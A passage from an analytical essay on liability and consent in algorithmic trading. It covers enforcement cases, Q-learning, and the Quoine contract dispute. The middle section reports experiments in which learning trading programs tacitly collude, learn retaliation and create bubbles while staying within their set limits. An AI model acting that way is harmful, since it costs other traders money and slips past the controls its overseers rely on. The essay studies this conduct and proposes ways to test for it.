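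Dividing the blame among firms is also difficult. Yadav describes a faulty Goldman Sachs program that bought around 800,000 options contracts in 17 minutes while other firms kept trading with it. If those firms were liable for continuing, their programs might all withdraw at the first sign of trouble, and prices could collapse for lack of buyers or sellers.

The cases support parts of her argument. Coscia's conviction fits her view that an intent test works for obvious manipulation. Thakkar's trial adds a difficulty, because the person who understands the code may not be the one with the motive. Knight had broken the market access rule for at least a year before the SEC acted, which fits the weak enforcement she expects.

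Knight also shows a weakness in the argument. The $12 million penalty was less than 3% of the $460 million the firm lost on its own trades. Other traders received worse prices in some shares and better ones in others, so most of the identifiable cost fell on Knight. A firm that stands to lose this much already has a strong reason to test its router. In spoofing, by contrast, other traders bear the loss and the spoofer keeps the profit.

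Yadav also makes errors sound harder to avoid than they were at Knight and Citigroup, where a simple check could have prevented each incident. A negligence standard works well for such cases but poorly for her harder case, in which every firm has tested its program properly and the programs cause a crash only by reacting to one another.

Enforcement since 2025 is similarly mixed, with one case leading to action against two firms for carelessness and against an individual for what he allegedly intended. In January 2025, two related investment advisers, Two Sigma Investments and Two Sigma Advisers, agreed to pay $90 million to settle SEC charges that they had taken years to fix known weaknesses in their trading models. An employee had been able to change the models without permission. That September, US prosecutors charged a former researcher at the firm with fraud over the changes.

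A case in India came closer to the problem of intent that Yadav describes. In July 2025, India's securities regulator temporarily barred the trading firm Jane Street from the market and ordered it to hand over about $570 million. The regulator alleged in an interim order that the firm had moved a bank share index to profit from much larger positions in options. Jane Street called the trades ordinary arbitrage and appealed. When trades are consistent with both explanations, a record of every order may not settle which is true.

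Routine supervision, such as the FCA's 2025 review of ten firms, avoids some of the problems with penalties, since the regulator does not have to prove intent or wait until the damage is too large for anyone to pay. Yadav prefers changing how markets are structured. She would make exchanges contribute to losses that a failed firm cannot cover, so that they have more reason to watch their members. She also suggests slowing trading slightly.

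### What setting parameters does to responsibility

A trader who approves an order can explain why she approved it. If she sets a program's parameters instead, she has to explain settings that may cover hundreds of thousands of orders. Investigators therefore look at what people did before and during the trading:

| Stage | What investigators examine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Why someone chose a setting and what it made the program do | Coscia's rules for cancelling large orders |
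| Testing | Whether the firm checked the program after changing it | Knight's failure to retest Power Peg in 2005 |
| Supervision | Whether people could recognise a problem and stop it | The alerts that Citigroup's staff did not act on |

If a program fails because of an honest mistake, records of why the firm chose a limit and how it tested the program are evidence of reasonable care. The same records can also prove intent, as Edge's written specification did in the civil case. Brokers can't avoid that risk by keeping no records, because they must document their controls, and Knight's incomplete description of its controls was itself a violation.

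Responsibility can also change while a program is running. Suppose a fault on Monday makes a market maker's program post large offers and cancel them whenever its small bid is filled. Nobody intended this, so it is not spoofing under US law, though an EU regulator might still object to the misleading orders. On Tuesday, the firm's surveillance software flags the pattern. The head of the trading desk sees that it is profitable and leaves the program running. She did not write the code or choose any of the orders, but from then on a prosecutor could argue that she intended to cancel them.

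## Do parameters still give control and consent when the program learns?

A program that learns by trial and error can develop a profitable strategy that nobody wrote, even if nothing malfunctions. The firm can still limit the program's orders, but the people who approve it may not know what strategy they are approving.

### Setting a rule and setting a goal

The market maker from the earlier examples gave its program a rule to lower both quotes by one cent for every 1,000 shares held. It could instead have set a goal, such as maximizing each day's profit minus a penalty for shares left over. The program would then try different quotes, record the results and settle on its own rule.

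This method is called reinforcement learning. In a simple version, Q-learning, the program keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. After each trade, it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (latest profit + *ρ* × best estimate for the next situation)

Here *α* is the weight on the newest result, and *ρ* is how much later profits count. Suppose that *α* is 0.01 and *ρ* is 0.95. The program loses 80 on an action it had valued at 20, and the best estimate for the next situation is also 20. The new estimate is

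0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × (−80 + 0.95 × 20) = 19.19

The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks one at random, because it would otherwise learn nothing more about actions with low estimates.

People still decide what counts as profit, which data the program sees, which actions it can take, how much it experiments and whether it keeps learning after launch. If they stop the learning, the finished table is a fixed rule, which they can test even if they don't understand it. If the learning continues, the program that passed the test gradually turns into a different one. With *α* at 0.01, the original estimate has a weight of 0.99ⁿ after *n* updates, which is about half after 69 updates and less than 1% after 500.

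### How many trades do learned programs choose?

A firm can use machine learning without letting it choose trades. A model may only forecast that a share will probably rise, with a person or a fixed rule acting on the forecast. It may only execute a purchase that a person has chosen, by learning when to send each child order. Or it may decide whether to buy.

The clearest evidence concerns execution, where Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, say reinforcement learning has gained momentum. They add that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on it, and that hedge funds often train execution programs in simulated markets first because learning with real money is slow and costly. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) goes further and describes a current wave that "automates the decisions themselves".

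It is hard to say how far that wave has reached. In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) noted that limited data hinders the study of these programs in real markets. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA tells firms to consider a new test when they retrain a machine-learning component, so supervisors expect to find such components, but the guidance doesn't show how many trades those components choose. The fastest traders at Eurex probably use few of them, since their chips can run only simple rules.

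The line between executing and choosing is also blurry. A TWAP program has to buy the pension fund's 50,000 shares. Dou and colleagues also call the programs they studied part of an execution team, but these programs receive a forecast and decide how much to buy.

### An experiment with two learning traders

Dou and colleagues built an artificial market to see how such programs would affect each other. In each period, a new asset trades and then pays out its true value, much like an option on its last day. The basic version has these participants:

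- two speculators, who know the true value in advance
- a noise trader, who buys or sells at random
- investors who ignore news about the value and buy more when the price is low
- a market maker, who sees only the combined orders of the speculators and the noise trader, and sets a price that balances the risk of mispricing the asset against the cost of holding it

Suppose the asset is usually worth $10.00, but both speculators know that this time it will pay $11.20. Every 100 shares they buy raises the price by one cent.

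| First speculator buys | Second speculator buys | Price | First one's profit | Second one's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | $10.80 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | $10.60 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | $10.70 | $2,000 | $1,500 |

They would both earn more by buying 3,000 shares each, as a cartel would. But each could then gain by buying more, so when they compete, they each buy 4,000.

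The researchers replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs. Each program received the previous price and the values of the previous and current assets, and after each trade it received its own profit. Neither program had access to the other's orders, and the two could not communicate. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, continuing each run until neither program's strategy had changed for a million periods.

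They measured collusion by comparing the programs' profits with those of competitors and of a cartel:

*Δ* = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

If each speculator in the example earned $1,720 on average, *Δ* would be 120 ÷ 200 = 0.6.

The programs earned more than they would have under competition across a wide range of settings. With more collusion, prices were further from true values and orders moved prices more. In the example, a cartel would cost anyone selling to the speculators 20 cents a share.

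When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, the programs learned to retaliate. For an asset worth $11.20, a price of $10.60 shows that both speculators traded cautiously, while $10.70 shows that one traded aggressively. The programs learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one, so neither gained for long by trading aggressively while the other held back. At first, each faced an opponent that often acted at random, and aggressive trading looked best. It became less profitable once both did it, and occasional experiments showed that caution was more profitable after moderate price moves. Cautious trading then produced more moderate moves, which sustained the pattern.

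In noisier markets, prices reveal too little for retaliation to work, but the programs still ended up trading cautiously. Suppose the noise trader happens to buy 10,000 shares, adding a dollar to the price. Each speculator loses $2,400 if both bought 4,000 shares, but only $1,200 if both bought 3,000. The program lowers its estimate of the larger purchase's profit and avoids that purchase, so it rarely gets the results that would correct for the bad luck. After good luck, the estimate is too high, but the program keeps making the larger purchase, and later results correct the estimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and the retaliation "artificial intelligence".

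Goldstein also describes follow-up simulations with programs that could plan ahead. The programs learned to buy together, creating a bubble, and then to sell together, causing a crash-like fall in prices.

### How realistic is it?

The programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to stabilize. If each period lasted a second, the shortest runs would take more than three years of trading and the longest more than 8,000. At a millisecond each, the runs would take from less than a day to about eight and a half years.

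Firms can shorten the wait by training programs in simulations, and better methods may need less training. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* reports research by Frick in which a newer method reached above-competitive prices much sooner than standard Q-learning. However, the programs in that research set product prices for sellers and had learned together from the start. Programs that different firms had trained separately would also have to learn to deal with each other.

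*Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) notes that market makers in an earlier version of the study used a fixed pricing rule. In the 2025 version, the market maker keeps re-estimating its rule from the last 10,000 periods, and the researchers report that their results hold even if it uses Q-learning itself. The 2024 paper also points out that real traders often both post quotes and bet on information, roles that are more separate in the model. The biggest difference from real markets is probably that only two traders in the model know the asset's value, and they know it exactly. Many firms study a heavily traded share, and in the experiments collusion weakened as the number of speculators grew.

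Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was none. They define it by behaviour: profits are above the competitive level, and each trader could gain briefly by deviating at the others' expense. Brown has a point about the noisy markets, where two poor learners profit by accident. His objection is weaker for retaliation, which serves the same purpose as a cartel's threats. The name makes no difference to someone who sells at $10.60, but it could matter to a prosecutor, who looks for communication or shared intent under competition law.

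The experiments show that learning programs can reach this result without anyone planning it. They don't show that it happens in real markets.

### Limits that still work, and harms they miss

The simulated programs colluded while staying inside limits that people had set. Each could choose from only 15 quantities, in a range slightly wider than the gap between a cartel's purchase and a competitor's. In the example, that range would be 2,900 to 4,100 shares. A firm would have no reason to set its risk controls to block any of these orders. A stricter limit could make things worse, because if both firms capped their purchases at 3,000 shares, the caps alone would produce the cartel's price.

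A fixed limit blocks the same orders whether a person wrote the strategy or a program learned it:

| Limit | What it can still stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar and maximum order size | An experiment with an absurd price or quantity | Two programs that have learned to hold back |
| Cap on total purchases | One program that keeps buying | Many programs buying at once, each within its own cap |
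| Daily loss limit | A learned strategy that loses money | A learned strategy that makes money at others' expense |
| Message limit | A rapid stream of experimental orders | A few misleading orders that have proved profitable |

Price and size limits are especially important for a program that learns in live trading. If the program sends a million orders a day and 1% are random experiments, 10,000 orders a day are not chosen for their expected results. The firm could set tighter limits for experiments than for other orders.

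Even good limits at every firm may not protect the market. As *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* explains, a market can work well with naive traders if their errors are independent, but programs trained on similar data may make the same errors. If 20 firms each let a program buy up to 100,000 shares, and all the programs misread the same news, together they could buy two million shares without any of them breaking its limit.

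A trading firm could test its program for learned retaliation before launch. In tests of pricing programs, researchers force one seller to cut its price and watch whether the others respond. A trading firm could make a simulated rival buy aggressively for one period and watch how its own program responds. This might reveal retaliation, but it would not detect programs that are cautious only because of bad luck in training. In live trading, an exchange or regulator is better placed than either of two competing firms to look for retaliation, because it can see both firms' orders.

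### If nobody foresaw the price, whose knowledge counts?

In *Quoine*, the court looked mainly at what B2C2's programmer had known, because the company's program was deterministic. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, had compared trading software with a kitchen blender. He thought the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, just as for a blender it is that of the person who adds the ingredients and switches it on. But he expected the law to develop, especially where a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own", and the Singapore Court of Appeal quoted him on this.

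Suppose a company like B2C2 trains a program in a simulated market where order books sometimes empty and faulty systems keep buying. The program learns to offer ether at 10 BTC whenever the book is empty. Nobody at the company chose that price or noticed it. Then a real exchange fails, and the exchange's computer buys ether at 10 BTC for customers who would never have agreed to that price.

If only the programmer's knowledge counts, the customers will probably lose, because the programmer set a goal without a particular price in mind. Cheong and Zou note that programmers choose a model's structure and training data but may not control the patterns it learns, and that some programs now write or modify other programs. A court could still examine the training. A programmer who deliberately filled the simulation with faulty buyers, so that the program would learn to exploit them, had much the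 same plan as one who typed in the price. Without such evidence, the test gives a firm more protection the less its staff understand its program.

The *Quoine* majority also considered what the person running the program learns before the contract forms. This reasoning applies easily to a learned strategy. If the head of the trading desk sees the 10 BTC offers in Monday's records and leaves the program running to profit from a broken exchange, it shouldn't matter that nobody wrote the rule. But this approach doesn't help if nobody reads the records, and firms that use another company's model may lack the access or expertise to understand them.

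Cheong and Zou propose that courts applying the law on unconscionable conduct ask what a reasonable firm in the same position ought to have known about the risks of its system. The test is mainly meant to protect customers who deal with a system they cannot understand. In one of their examples, an insurer's model prices travel policies using weather reports and social media. A court would ask whether the insurer should have foreseen harm to customers as a group, even if it knew nothing about the customer who sued.

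A court could ask whether ordinary testing by a trading firm would have revealed the offers at 10 BTC. A single test with an empty order book might have done so. EU and UK rules already require firms to test how their programs behave under stress, so a court would not have to invent a standard. If the program keeps learning, the firm's duty to test it would have to continue, because a test in January cannot reveal a price that the program learns in March.

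This standard does not fit neatly into Singapore's law of mistake, because even the more flexible equitable version requires unconscionable conduct. Judges would have to decide whether using a badly tested program is unconscionable.

Lord Mance, who wrote in dissent that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", avoids most of these difficulties by asking what a reasonable trader would have thought of the trade after learning the circumstances. His test works equally well whether a program learned the price or a person typed it, but it only helps when the error is obvious. If courts also count what the people running the program actually knew, the reasonable-firm standard is the best of these answers for less extreme prices, and a firm would gain nothing by staying ignorant.

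### What could a firm reasonably expect?

Under the UN Model Law on Automated Contracting, a surprising result alone does not stop a program's action from counting as its user's. The optional Article 8 can release a party from an unexpected action if, among other conditions, the user could not reasonably have expected it. UNCITRAL says this article focuses mainly on non-deterministic AI systems.

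The other party could reply that anyone who uses an unpredictable program should expect surprises. If courts accepted this, Article 8 would be useless in the cases it was mainly meant for. Courts could instead consider the limits the firm set. A firm that lets a program pay up to $51 can reasonably expect it to pay $50.90, even if nobody can explain why it did. The firm has a better case for calling the order unexpected if a fault lets the program pay $500. This approach would also give firms a reason to set meaningful limits, but it would need an exception for firms that set none, which could otherwise call every order unexpected.

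A trader might have a good argument about what a program had learned but be unable to prove it. The drafters considered requiring parties to disclose information, which might have included a program's operating records, but left this to other laws. They also acknowledged that such information might not be available, especially if another company supplied the system.

### Is this still consent?

A firm's counterparty could argue that learning changes nothing essential. The firm chose the goal, trained the program, connected it to the exchange and keeps the profits, and the counterparty still sees only an offer. The *Quoine* majority described the parties as content to accept what their programs did, at least "within the ambit of their programmed parameters", and a learning program can have such parameters too.

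The opposing argument is that a person asked to approve a rule can work out what it will do in a given situation and reject it if she dislikes the answer, but a person asked to approve a goal may have no practical way to do this. The limits she sets show how much she is willing to risk, but not which trades she thinks are sensible. If the program keeps learning, even a careful approval goes out of date, which makes this objection stronger than Scholz's similar objection to black-box contracts.

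Between the two parties to a trade, the first argument should usually win. The seller relied on a definite offer, and the firm was in a better position to test its program. The firm consented only in a weak sense, but hard limits make that consent more meaningful, especially if the firm has stopped the learning and tested the result. This reasoning is much less convincing for harm to other people. If two programs have learned not to compete and a seller receives 20 cents less as a result, she has agreed to the price but not to a market without competition. The limits that the two firms set on their own losses would not protect her.

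A firm could at least keep its approval up to date. Each night, it could run the same recorded market data through the approved program and the current one, and require a new approval once 5% of the orders differed. The person who approved the program would then know that it had changed, though not whether the new orders were better or worse.
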